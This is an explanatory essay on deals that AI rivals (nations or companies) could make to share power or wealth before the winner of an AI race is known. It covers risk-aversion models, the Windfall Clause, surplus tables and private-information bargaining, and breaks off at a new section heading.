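# Deals to share advanced AI before a winner is known, and whether time for them is running out

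## What a deal before the winner is known is, and why it needs uncertainty

An ex ante deal over advanced AI is an agreement to share power, wealth or access that rivals make before they know which of them will win. The parties can be countries, companies or groups within one country, and the reasoning that recommends such a deal to them is the reasoning behind insurance. An owner can insure a house against lightning on any day until lightning strikes it. Up to then the owner gains by paying a small certain sum to escape a small chance of ruin, and the insurer gains by collecting such sums from many owners. After the strike there is no risk left to trade, only a bill, and no insurer will take it on. Fin Moorhouse draws the comparison in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI;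 AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

Rivals over AI have no insurer outside the contest, so a deal between them is closer to mutual insurance, in which members pay into a shared fund that compensates whoever suffers a loss. Moorhouse gives an example with two parties and two equally likely futures. Each party wins in one of them, and the winner ends up with 100 units of resources and the loser with 25. Suppose each party values resources by their square root, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much to it. Without a deal, each party's expected value is 7.5, the average of 10 for winning and 5 for losing. If they agree to split the total evenly whatever happens, each is certain to get 62.5 units, which it values at about 7.9.

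The agreement changes neither the total of 125 units nor each party's average of 62.5. The whole gain comes from risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. The gain exists only before the parties know who holds the 100 units. After that, the party that has them would have to give up 37.5 and would get nothing in return.

### Sharing power before the race ends

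The best-known statement of the idea for AI is a short passage in MacAskill and Moorhouse's long paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They consider a race between the United States and China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In principle, they write, the two countries could bind themselves in advance to an agreement that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could accept, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of it. Once the race is over, the winner no longer has this reason to share.

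The guaranteed share is deliberately set at 20% to match the country's 20% chance of winning everything. That chance is worth, on average, a fifth of everything, so the guarantee reduces the country's risk without changing its average share. The same holds for the rival, which has the other 80% chance. If the rival is also risk-averse, it prefers a certain 80% to a gamble that leaves it with nothing one time in five. The deal therefore insures both sides, since each gives up part of what it would get by winning in return for a share if it loses.

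The leader is the side more likely to win if there is no deal, and the laggard is the side less likely to. A leader with 80% odds could still lose, so it still has reason to insure against losing. Winning means gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), how large a lead is needed depends on what everyone else has. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Being able to destroy rivals may also be far from enough to dominate them, since that could require being safe from any attack they might make.

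MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss power-sharing in response to the objection that we need not prepare now for problems superintelligence will create, because superintelligence can also help to solve them. They accept that waiting makes sense for many problems, but not for this one, since superintelligence cannot restore the uncertainty about who will win that made the deal worthwhile. They see the same pattern within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will work harder to keep it, and the restrictions will come too late.

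Moorhouse takes the risks of signing early seriously. People usually do better to put off large, irreversible decisions until they know more, and rivals who sign now may not understand what they are giving away. The eventual winner will inevitably wish it had not signed, just as the owner of a house that never burns could have saved the premiums. It is worse if a party later sees that its reasoning was bad even given what it knew at the time. Moorhouse suggests caps on how much anyone can sign away and clauses that void a plainly foolish deal, but concedes that none of these safeguards is foolproof. Still, parties that wait for full knowledge give up the insurance that an early deal provides.

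### The veil of ignorance

Philosophers and economists have long tested fairness by asking how someone would judge an arrangement without knowing their own position in it. The economist John Harsanyi set out a version of this test in 1953 and restated it in 1955. His observer compares whole societies without knowing whose place they will take. From 1955 on, the observer would take on that person's tastes as well as their income. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, breaks the argument into three steps. Being impartial means judging as if ignorant of one's own position, being ignorant of it means having an equal chance of every position, and an observer who weighs those chances as rational gamblers do will prefer the society with the highest average welfare. Mongin finds the step from ignorance to equal chances the easiest to attack, because not knowing the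 odds is different from knowing that they are even.

John Rawls named the device the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and made it hide much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's parties know general facts about economics and psychology but no particular facts about themselves or their society, such as their own class, race, talents, religion and values, or their society's history. Rawls also barred them from estimating how likely they were to end up in any given position. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would accept economic inequality only in the form that most benefits the worst off.

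Real rivals are behind a far thinner veil than either of these. Washington knows which country it governs, what it values, how many chips its companies own and roughly how their models compare with Chinese ones. It doesn't know how the contest will end, but it has some evidence, so it may put the odds at 70 to 30 rather than even.

That leaves room for bargaining power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls objected that the parties to John Locke's social contract know their own circumstances, so the rich and powerful can use that knowledge to extract better terms. Rivals over AI will do the same, and a leader with a 70% chance of winning will want more than half. An ex ante deal can therefore be well short of fair in Rawls's sense, since it only has to be better for each side than gambling on the race. Forethought suggests that the more evenly the parties share their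 ignorance, the closer their bargain is likely to come to the arrangement that does most for everyone's welfare, a weaker form of Harsanyi's result.

Rawls's veil is also a thought experiment, which anyone can do at any time by agreeing to disregard certain facts. The rivals really don't know who will win, and once they find out, they can't go back to not knowing. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract binds nobody, but the rivals' agreement would be an actual treaty signed by two governments, so his objection doesn't apply to it.

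### A version for companies

The best-known proposal of this kind for companies is the Windfall Clause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford developed it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI company sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever reach a level no company has reached before. The money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would spend it for the benefit of people everywhere.

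Payment depends on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. An illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and among existing companies only the oil producer Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket.

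O'Keefe and colleagues say a company might sign to earn goodwill among customers, to gain an edge in hiring researchers who care about such things, and to lower the risk that governments will tax or seize the business. The cost of signing is small as long as the windfall is unlikely. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and then owing $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the present cost of the pledge at about $649 million. (Plain compounding from 2019 gives a figure closer to $1 billion, which doesn't change the point.) For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $447 million in cash that year. If the chance of the windfall were 50% instead of 1%, with everything else the same, their figure would be more than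 $30 billion.

Timing may also matter in law. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for the head of a small company and eventually yielded more than $5 billion. If they are right, a board has a good defence if it signs when the windfall is remote, and a weaker one if it signs when the windfall is in sight.

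Unlike the bargain between Washington and Beijing, the Windfall Clause doesn't protect its signatories if they lose, because it benefits the public rather than the losing companies. Uncertainty makes a company more willing to sign because it may never have to pay. In a deal between rivals, uncertainty gives each side a reason to make a promise, because it may lose and need the promise it received in return. A company that is sure it will win has neither reason, though it may still want the goodwill.

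### What the argument needs

Rivals can gain from an ex ante deal only if the contest is undecided and they believe both that it is undecided and that someone will win it. If both expected to end up roughly level whatever they did, neither would have much to insure against.

The case for a deal depends on the prize being large and lasting. A laggard that could catch up five years later would face only a setback, and it could bargain again then. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think a lead in AI might not wear off. A country or company in front could secure scarce minerals and chip materials for itself, build on the high seas or in space before others can, or shape regulation in its favor. If growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead widens even when both sides follow the same path. A ruler with a loyal automated army would also need far fewer human supporters, whose defection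 has been a common way for regimes to fall. These arguments concern a technology that does not yet exist, and the more a reader doubts them, the weaker the case for a deal will seem.

Risk aversion is the condition that people most often assume without checking. It is plausible for anyone who wants wealth and security, since the first tenth of an enormous fortune does more for its owner than the last tenth. It is less plausible for a government that cares chiefly about being first, or for an ideologue who values each additional settled star as much as the one before. Two parties who are indifferent to risk gain nothing from a deal. If only one is risk-averse, both can still gain, because the other can insure it in return for a share somewhat larger than the insurer's odds of winning.

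The two sides must also roughly agree on those odds. If each is convinced it has an 80% chance of winning, their expectations add up to 160% of the prize, and no split will satisfy them unless both strongly dislike risk. Finally, the deal needs a way to hold the winner to its terms, because the winner will owe the most and be best able to refuse, and no court has authority over the great powers.

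### Sharing the prize and making the race safe

A sharing agreement settles what the winner of the race owes the loser, while safety rules, such as common tests for dangerous models or a hotline for accidents, govern how the rivals behave during the race. Two governments could sign one kind of agreement without the other. A side certain of victory may still want safety rules, because an accident in its rival's laboratory could hurt it too, but a promise to share offers that side no insurance.

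Sharing deals and safety rules can support each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a race rewards whoever cuts the most corners on safety, and a rival with a guaranteed share has less reason to cut them. But progress on safety rules is poor evidence that anyone intends to share. The SALT and START treaties limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and compliance was checked by satellites and later also by inspectors. The treaties did not entitle either side to a share of anything if the other won the Cold War.

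## How the gains from a deal shrink as one side's odds rise

A deal to share advanced AI is worth most when the contest is a coin toss, and it loses value as one side becomes the favourite. An appendix to Forethought's March 2026 paper works out how much, in a model small enough to check by hand. The United States and China compete for a decisive strategic advantage, and without a deal exactly one of them gets it. The winner then controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries put the probability of an American win at p and of a Chinese win at 1 − p. (Rivals who disagree about p have a harder problem.)

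Each side values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase adds 1 to their value. One unit has a value of 0, ten units 1, and 10,000 units 4. Going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This implies strong risk aversion, much stronger than the square root does in the example with two equally likely futures.

Without a deal, the United States faces a gamble that yields a utility of 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 4p. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the United States values as much as the gamble. The base-10 logarithm of that amount must also be 4p, so the amount is 10^(4p) units. By the same reasoning, China's certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1−p)) units.

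At even odds both come to 10^2, or 100 units. Each country would be as content with a guaranteed 100 units as with a coin toss for 10,000, although the coin toss yields about 5,000 on average. A deal needs only 200 units to match what both sides expect from racing, and the other 9,800 are surplus. At any odds the surplus is

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

| American odds of winning | Least the US will accept (units) | Least China will accept (units) | Surplus (units) | American shares that both sides prefer to no deal |
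|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 1% to 99% |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 | 6% to 99.8% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 16% to 99.9% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 40% to 99.97% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 63% to 99.98% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 91% to 99.99% |

Moorhouse gives the surpluses at 50%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and the ranges at 50% and 99%. The other rows and ranges are illustrations using the same formulas.

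The surplus loses only about a seventh of its value as the American odds rise from 50% to 80%, then almost nine tenths of what remains as they rise from 80% to 99%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the rise in the minimum the leader will accept. As China's position worsens, its minimum falls from 100 units to about 1, which adds about 99 units to the surplus, but the American minimum rises by more than 9,000 over the same range. The laggard's greater willingness to concede can't offset that rise because its minimum was already so low.

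For the same reason, the leader accepts fewer splits as its odds rise. An even split gives each side 5,000 units, whose logarithm is about 3.7. The United States prefers that to racing as long as 4p is no more than 3.7, which means until its odds, p, reach about 92%. China stops preferring it when the American odds fall below about 8%. Outside those limits, some splits are still better than racing for both sides, but they all heavily favour the leader.

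Some of these numbers are hard to believe. In the model, a United States with 80% odds of winning would accept as little as 16% of everything, even though racing would bring it 80% on average. The 80–20 bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse had in mind is well within the range of acceptable deals, but a real leader would surely hold out for more than 16%. That is a reason to examine the logarithm before relying on the exact thresholds.

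### Why both sides should expect the surplus to fall

The timing argument concerns a single contest in which news keeps moving the odds. Moorhouse shows that waiting shrinks the surplus on average, whatever the odds are today. The surplus may still grow in some cases, such as when a leader at 80% slips back towards even.

Rational forecasters can't expect their own estimate to drift in a particular direction. If both governments expected next month's news to lift the American odds from 80% to 85%, they should raise their estimate now. So the average of tomorrow's possible odds, weighted by their likelihood, must equal today's odds. This property makes the odds a martingale. The technology itself can still follow a trend. A country building chip factories faster than its rival may well have a bigger lead next year, but today's odds already take that into account.

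The surplus curve is also concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere. (Its second derivative is −16(ln 10)² times the sum of the two certainty equivalents, which is always negative.) A step away from even odds lowers the surplus more than an equal step towards them raises it. The surplus therefore falls on average across good and bad news.

How much news reduces the average surplus from a deal depends on the current odds. Suppose the American odds are 50% and news is equally likely to move them to 40% or 60%. The surplus drops from 9,800 to 9,709 either way, a loss of 91 units. Now suppose the odds are 90% and the news is half as large, moving them to 85% or 95%. The surplus changes from 6,016 to either 7,484 or 3,688, an average loss of about 430 units. At even odds, five-point news would reduce the surplus by only about 22 units.

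Odds can also change when the rivals learn more about the race, even if the gap between them stays the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race or pause. If both pause, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ reflects how uncertain it is that the lead will decide the race. A lead of about 2.2σ gives 90% odds. Suppose the two sides then learn that the outcome depends on luck half as much as they had thought, so that σ halves. The same lead now gives nearly 99% odds, and by Moorhouse's formula the surplus falls from about 6,000 units to about 1,100.

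Real forecasters are slightly less rational than the argument requires. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved that when a rational observer follows a yes-or-no question until the answer is known, the squares of the changes in the observer's estimate add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first estimate. They compared this kind of benchmark with forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, which suggests that people tended to move too far from even odds and then come back.

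If governments make the same mistake, a leader's apparent 90% odds are slightly too high on average, and some of the lost surplus should return. The correction looks small. When the odds are 90% and news moves them by five points, an excess of 20% implies a drift back towards even of about 0.05 percentage points. As an illustration, that would restore about 19 of the 430 units.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found instead that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Rivals who did the same would revise their odds too much after every minor model release and then be slow to accept a real breakthrough. Since a deal depends on the odds the parties believe, a leader that is slow to recognise its own victory would stay willing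 to share for somewhat longer than the true odds warrant.

### Who gains by waiting

Moorhouse finds that if the two sides always divide the surplus in the same proportion, the leader has reason to hold out and the laggard has reason to sign early. One might instead expect the laggard to delay, hoping its luck turns, and the leader to settle while it is ahead.

Suppose the American odds are 90% and the sides always split the surplus evenly. A deal today gives the United States its minimum of 3,981 units plus half of the 6,016-unit surplus, or 6,989, and gives China 3,011. If they instead wait for the five-point news, the United States will get 6,254 units if the news is bad and 8,154 if it is good. Even after allowing for its dislike of risk, it values that prospect at 7,141 units, 152 more than today's terms. China will get the remaining 3,746 or 1,846, a prospect it values at only 2,630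 units, 381 less than today's terms.

China can therefore persuade the United States to settle now by offering it a larger share. If China takes 250 units less today, the United States gets 7,239 and China gets 2,761. Both do better than they would by waiting, because the concession comes out of the surplus that delay would destroy. Moorhouse appeals here to the Coase theorem, the economic result that parties who can bargain freely and easily will not pass up a joint gain.

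If the sides are certain to sign tomorrow, however, delay destroys no resources, because they will still have 10,000 units to divide. They lose protection against tomorrow's news, which in the illustration is worth about 229 units to the two of them together. The 430-unit fall in surplus measures how much less they will gain from a deal compared with no deal. That matters when negotiating uses up resources and may fail, since a small gain may not justify the attempt.

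The simplest way for a laggard to compensate the leader is to accept a smaller guaranteed share, but it could also offer money, territory or trade concessions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon points out that states often made such trades in the past. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Fearon adds that nationalism has since made it harder to win domestic support for such trades.

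The sides may also split the surplus unevenly. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) models two bargainers who each choose how tough to be, knowing that toughness makes a breakdown more likely. The more risk-averse bargainer gets the smaller share, so the fear of losing that creates the gain from a deal also weakens the side that feels it more.

A leader that holds out is taking a gamble. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) compares the leader's choice to that of startup founders, who can sell now or keep going in the hope of a better offer. The discount website Groupon refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that.

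Moorhouse concludes that rivals will make such deals early or never. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, replying to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, disputes the "never". The commenter suggests that some kinds of agent might compensate the losers afterwards without having promised to, because they would honour the insurance deal they would have wanted beforehand. As the commenter grants, some parties may not reason this way by the time it matters, so a side that is behind would be rash to rely on being compensated.

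### How much depends on the dislike of risk

The results so far assume that each side values resources by their logarithm. If each side instead values resources by their square root, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 1, so the American gamble has an expected value of 1 + 99p and a certainty equivalent of (1 + 99p)² units. If each side values resources in proportion to their amount, the two sides' certainty equivalents add up to the whole prize, leaving no gain from a deal. The figures for both cases are illustrative.

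| How each side values resources | Surplus at 50% odds (units) | Surplus at 90% odds (units) | Odds above which the leader refuses an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9,800 | 6,016 | about 92% |
| Square root | about 4,900 | 1,763 | about 70% |
| In proportion | none | none | 50% |

If each side values a share at its square root, the surplus from a deal halves at even odds and falls by more than two thirds when one side has a 90% chance of winning. The range of odds in which both sides would accept an even split also narrows, from between 8% and 92% to between 30% and 70%, so even a side with a moderate lead, such as a 75% chance of winning, would refuse equal terms.

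With the square root, the surplus still falls faster as the odds climb, but its fall now speeds up at a constant rate. News that moves the odds five points up or down therefore reduces the surplus by an average of 49 units, whether the odds start at 50% or at 90%. With the logarithm, the average loss is about twenty times as large at 90% as at 50%. So any pair of risk-averse rivals with these stakes should expect to lose something by waiting, but whether that loss grows suddenly as one side nears certain victory depends on how strongly they fear ruin.

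Parties who are indifferent to risk might still trade because they want different things. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs planets for their iron and carbon and another that needs stars for energy, so each can give up what it wants less. The gains from such a trade would still be available after the race ended if the loser had something left to trade.

If only one side dislikes risk, the surplus from a deal depends heavily on which side it is. At 90% odds, the surplus is about 5,000 units if the leader values resources by their logarithm and the laggard values them in proportion to their amount. If the laggard is the cautious one instead, the surplus is only about 1,000, which leaves the laggard little to bargain with. The surplus is larger with a cautious leader because the leader has most of the expected winnings, and so has much more to insure.

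Tarar (2022) notes that in formal models of conflict, a strong enough preference for risk, rather than mere indifference to it, removes the bargaining range altogether. In Moorhouse's set-up, which has 10,000 units to divide, suppose each side values resources by their square. At even odds, each side then demands about 7,071 units to give up its gamble, for a total of about 14,142. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a brain twice as large is worth four times as much, and would therefore rather have a 50% chance at all the matter in reach than half of it for certain. He thinks such agents are rare.

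### Are governments and companies risk-averse about this?

Fearon thinks most national leaders either dislike risk or are indifferent to it when they could lose their state. A leader who liked such risks would resemble a compulsive gambler, accepting one bet after another until the regime was gone. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been such a leader. He shows that two states that dislike risk would have settlements they both prefer to fighting, even if fighting did no harm. The harm from fighting widens the range of these settlements, and that extra range remains when one side is sure to win. This is why shared harms, such as a possible disaster, can matter even to a certain victor.

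His argument is plausible for a gamble that could end a country, but it leaves open what the states are counting. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, objects that calling a state risk-averse is meaningless unless its goal comes in units that can be added and compared. Even then, the label depends on the units. In one of O'Neill's examples, an investor chooses between a known and an unknown rate of return. The same preferences count as risk-seeking if he measures the outcome by the interest rate and risk-averse if he measures it by the final sum.

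Moorhouse's use of units of resources hides this difficulty. Nobody knows how many units to assign to being the world's leading power, or to having a neighbour that can't threaten you. The idea of a deal survives this objection, because one can ask whether Washington would prefer a particular guarantee to its chance of winning outright, without labelling its attitude to risk. But the objection does mean that no general fact about a government's attitude to risk can settle which curve to use.

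Public opinion may also stop leaders from accepting deals that are worthwhile according to the formulas. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, gave a large sample of American adults an account of a dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They randomly varied how much territory each country got, whether it came by settlement or war, and how aggressively the Russian leader spoke. Then they asked whether respondents approved of the president's handling of the dispute.

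Approval of a settlement was highest at an even split and fell when the United States got more than half. Below half, respondents cared much more about the difference between 30% and 50% than about the difference between nothing and 30%. A president who wanted to maximise approval would therefore rather gamble than accept a small share. Aggressive talk from the Russian side strengthened this incentive by lowering approval of settlements below an even split and raising approval after a successful war by 18 percentage points.

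By Moorhouse's formula, a laggard with 5% odds of winning should be willing to settle for less than one five-thousandth of the prize. But if its public won't accept much less than half, a deal is realistic only while the leader would still agree to an even split. The leader stops agreeing once its odds of winning pass about 92% with logarithmic utility, or about 70% with square-root utility.

One survey about Arctic land can't establish that for AI, because Chinese leaders don't face American voters and nobody in the survey's story had done much to earn the territory. Gottfried and Trager cite research in which people judge a fair share partly by who put in the effort. Both countries are putting enormous effort into AI, so the leader's public may well think more than half is fair, and the laggard's public may disagree.

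The evidence on politicians is mixed. *Are political representatives more risk-loving than the electorate?* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 298 members of the German federal parliament and four state parliaments, fewer than three in ten of those contacted. These politicians described themselves as more willing to take risks than the public did, averaging 6.4 against 4.8 on the same scale in 2012, and chose riskier options in a hypothetical investment. In the experiment reported in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less risk-averse than students when they stood to gain and less risk-seeking when they stood to lose, so they were closer to neutral in both cases. *Risk preferences in future military leaders* (Bell, Engel and colleagues, 2018) found that cadets at the American military academy at West Point, who may one day advise on a war, were risk-averse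 on average.

These results don't rule out a deal, because leaders can be bolder than the average voter and still be cautious about the fate of the country. But they suggest that the logarithm may overstate the gains from a deal. The square root, or something between it and simple proportion, may be a safer guess for a confident government that can imagine living with second place.

Companies probably have less to insure than countries. Heß and colleagues note that entrepreneurs tend to have a high appetite for risk. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies has some protection whichever of them wins. And the founders of a company that loses the race will usually still be very rich, so their loss would be much smaller than a fall to 1 unit in 10,000.

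### If the winner does not take everything

How much the loser keeps matters as much as its attitude to risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser keeps 1 − W, where W ranges from 0 to 1. When W is small, coming second is disappointing but bearable. We can illustrate this by using Moorhouse's logarithm and total of about 10,000 units, but letting the loser keep more of them.

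| What the winner and the loser get without a deal (units) | Surplus at 50% odds (units) | Surplus at 90% odds (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 1 | 9,800 | 6,016 |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,530 |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 202 | 73 |

If the loser would keep a tenth of the world's resources, the surplus from a deal at even odds shrinks by more than half. At 60–40 odds in either direction, almost none of it is left. A laggard that expects to keep its territory, its nuclear deterrent and a working economy after losing has much less reason to sign than one that expects to live at the victor's mercy. The same is true of a leader considering its own possible defeat.

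The prize can also grow so large that each side's share matters less. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI could change the incentives for conflict, imagines resources growing a thousandfold. Someone who has half of today's resources and values them by their logarithm would gain one step from each tenfold increase. They would gain 3 steps by getting half of the new total and about 3.26 by getting 90% of it, so the smaller share provides more than nine tenths of the larger one's benefit. The essay adds that the logarithm may understate how little the difference matters, since most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. But it concedes that people who want power over others are a problem for this reasoning. No growth in resources can compensate them for the control over a rival that they would lose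 by sharing.

It is unclear whether a lead in AI will be decisive. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI races with other coordination failures, argues that even a large lead may not last, because rivals may arrive soon after the winner or get the technology through espionage or independent discovery. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converge under some assumptions, but under others the gap keeps widening until the bloc behind can no longer catch up, either because AI speeds up AI research or because widespread use funds further investment.

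Doubt about whether anyone will win reduces the gains from a deal far less than knowing that the loser will be fine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody wins and the two countries end up with 5,000 units each. Otherwise, one gets 10,000 units and the other gets 1, with each equally likely to win. With logarithmic utility, the surplus from a deal is still about 8,600 units, because each country faces a one-in-four chance of ruin, which is worth insuring against.

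The same doubt about whether anyone will win can increase the gains from a deal even when the leader is obvious. Suppose the United States would have a 99% chance of winning a decisive contest, but there is a 50% chance that no contest is ever decisive and the countries end up level. The surplus is then about 3,200 units, compared with 879 if someone is bound to win. The deal would insure the United States against never turning its lead into dominance, and it would want at least 68% of the total to sign.

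## What hidden and disputed knowledge about rivals does to a deal

In Forethought's model, Washington and Beijing always agree on the odds. Real rivals keep secrets, get news at different times and read the same evidence differently. Some of these differences prevent deals that the model allows, while others keep a generous deal possible even after one side has pulled ahead.

### News that comes before the insurance

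The simplest case is news that reaches everyone at once. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considered people who can trade claims on goods but can't produce more. If someone announces tomorrow's weather before they trade, those who dislike risk are worse off on average, so they would pay a forecaster to keep quiet.

Suppose two farmers own fields on different soils. In a wet year one harvests 81 sacks of grain and the other 9, and in a dry year the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and the value each farmer places on a harvest is the square root of the number of sacks. If they agree in spring to pool their harvests, each gets 45 sacks whatever the weather. But if a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer it favors will refuse to pool. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 81 sacks or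 9, with an average value of 6, the same as a certain 36 sacks. The early forecast leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent of 9 sacks.

The same forecast does no harm once the farmers have signed. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) mentions a medical case of the same problem. In a survey of families with a hereditary mutation that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% of those interviewed declined a free test for it. One reason they gave was the risk of losing their health insurance.

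Hirshleifer made an exception for news that people can use to produce more. If the forecast helped both farmers choose better crops and raised every harvest by more than a quarter, they would prefer to hear it early, even without pooling. *The Two Faces of Information* describes public information as also helping people insure themselves, while weakening the insurance they can get from one another. A country that learns it is behind in AI can spend more on its own defences, but its rival will be less willing to share.

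### Treaties signed before countries know their stakes

Economists have found a similar effect in environmental treaties. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) argue that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect each of them. Talks are therefore more likely to succeed if they happen early, and better science can make agreement harder.

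*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) sets out the three-country model behind this result. Every country benefits from the total cut in pollution but pays for its own cuts. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while a country outside the treaty considers only itself. For example, suppose the countries gain 1, 2 and 3 from each unit of cuts anywhere, and each pays half the square of its own cuts.

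Before the three countries know which of them has which stake, each expects to gain 2 per unit cut. If all three sign, each cuts 6 units and expects a net gain of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18, but in the model an indifferent country signs. Once the stakes are known, the country with a stake of 1 gets nothing from the full treaty and 10.5 from staying out, so it leaves. No treaty between two countries is stable either, so the average gain falls to about 9.7.

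In this model, signing early helps because ignorance makes the countries alike, and because the treaty creates a benefit that they would not create separately. The governments are indifferent to risk, so they do not sign as insurance. Forethought gives a different reason for haste, for rivals who are dividing a fixed prize.

Later work narrowed the result. Finus and Pintassilgo found that learning does harm when it reveals which countries gain most, but helps when it reveals only how much every country gains, because all of them can then match their efforts to the size of the problem. Side payments can also reverse the original result. If the countries that gain most can compensate reluctant ones, total welfare with ten or more countries is higher when they learn first. Fujita extended the three-country model to any number of countries, found that the timing of talks made little difference,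 and attributed this to the treatment of side payments.

*International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion* (Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph, 2014) adds risk aversion to a related model in which nobody knows how harmful pollution is. Learning this first can help moderately cautious countries, but it hurts very cautious ones, because they all cut pollution as a precaution before they know the facts, and some stop afterward.

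The distinction between news about who gains and news about how much everyone gains applies well to AI. A test showing that one country's models are far ahead is the kind of news that harms a deal, but a finding that applies equally to everyone's models may not be. Side payments are less likely to help with AI than with the environment, because an environmental treaty creates new gains that can be used to pay a reluctant country, while a promise to share a prize creates none once the winner is known.

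### Strength that only its owner can see

People outside a laboratory may never see its test results. Fearon treats such private information as one of two reasons why rational states can end up in a war that both would rather avoid. States know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and they have an incentive to misrepresent both because a state that seems strong gets better terms. The other reason is that states can't commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

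Private information can stop a deal even in Forethought's 10,000-unit contest. Suppose the United States may have made a secret breakthrough that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%. China can't tell whether it has, and makes one final offer. With logarithmic utility, the United States will accept no less than 6,310 units if it has the breakthrough, but as little as 100 if it doesn't. China can offer 6,310 and be sure of a deal, or offer 100 and risk a refusal.

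China does better with the low offer if it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is below about 11%. If both sides value resources by their square root, the United States would accept no less than about 9,030 units with the breakthrough and 2,550 without it, and China should risk the low offer if it puts the chance of a breakthrough below about 69%. If the United States has the breakthrough, it refuses and the race goes on, even though both sides would have preferred a deal on other terms. A milder dislike of risk makes this failure more likely, because China has less to fear from a refusal.

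Talking doesn't solve this, because an American government without a breakthrough would gain over 6,000 units by persuading China that it had one. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) addresses why anyone should respond to a rival's unverifiable claim that its alternative to a deal has improved.

Proposing a deal can also look like weakness. Suppose China thinks it as likely as not that the United States has made a breakthrough, and the United States proposes an even split of 5,000 units each. The United States would never settle for that if it had a breakthrough, so China can infer that it doesn't. China's estimate of the American odds drops from 72.5% to 50%, and the minimum China will accept rises from about 13 units to 100. China also now knows that the United States would accept as little as 100. Each government may therefore wait for the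 other to propose an even split, even if it would gladly accept one.

### Models that laboratories hold back

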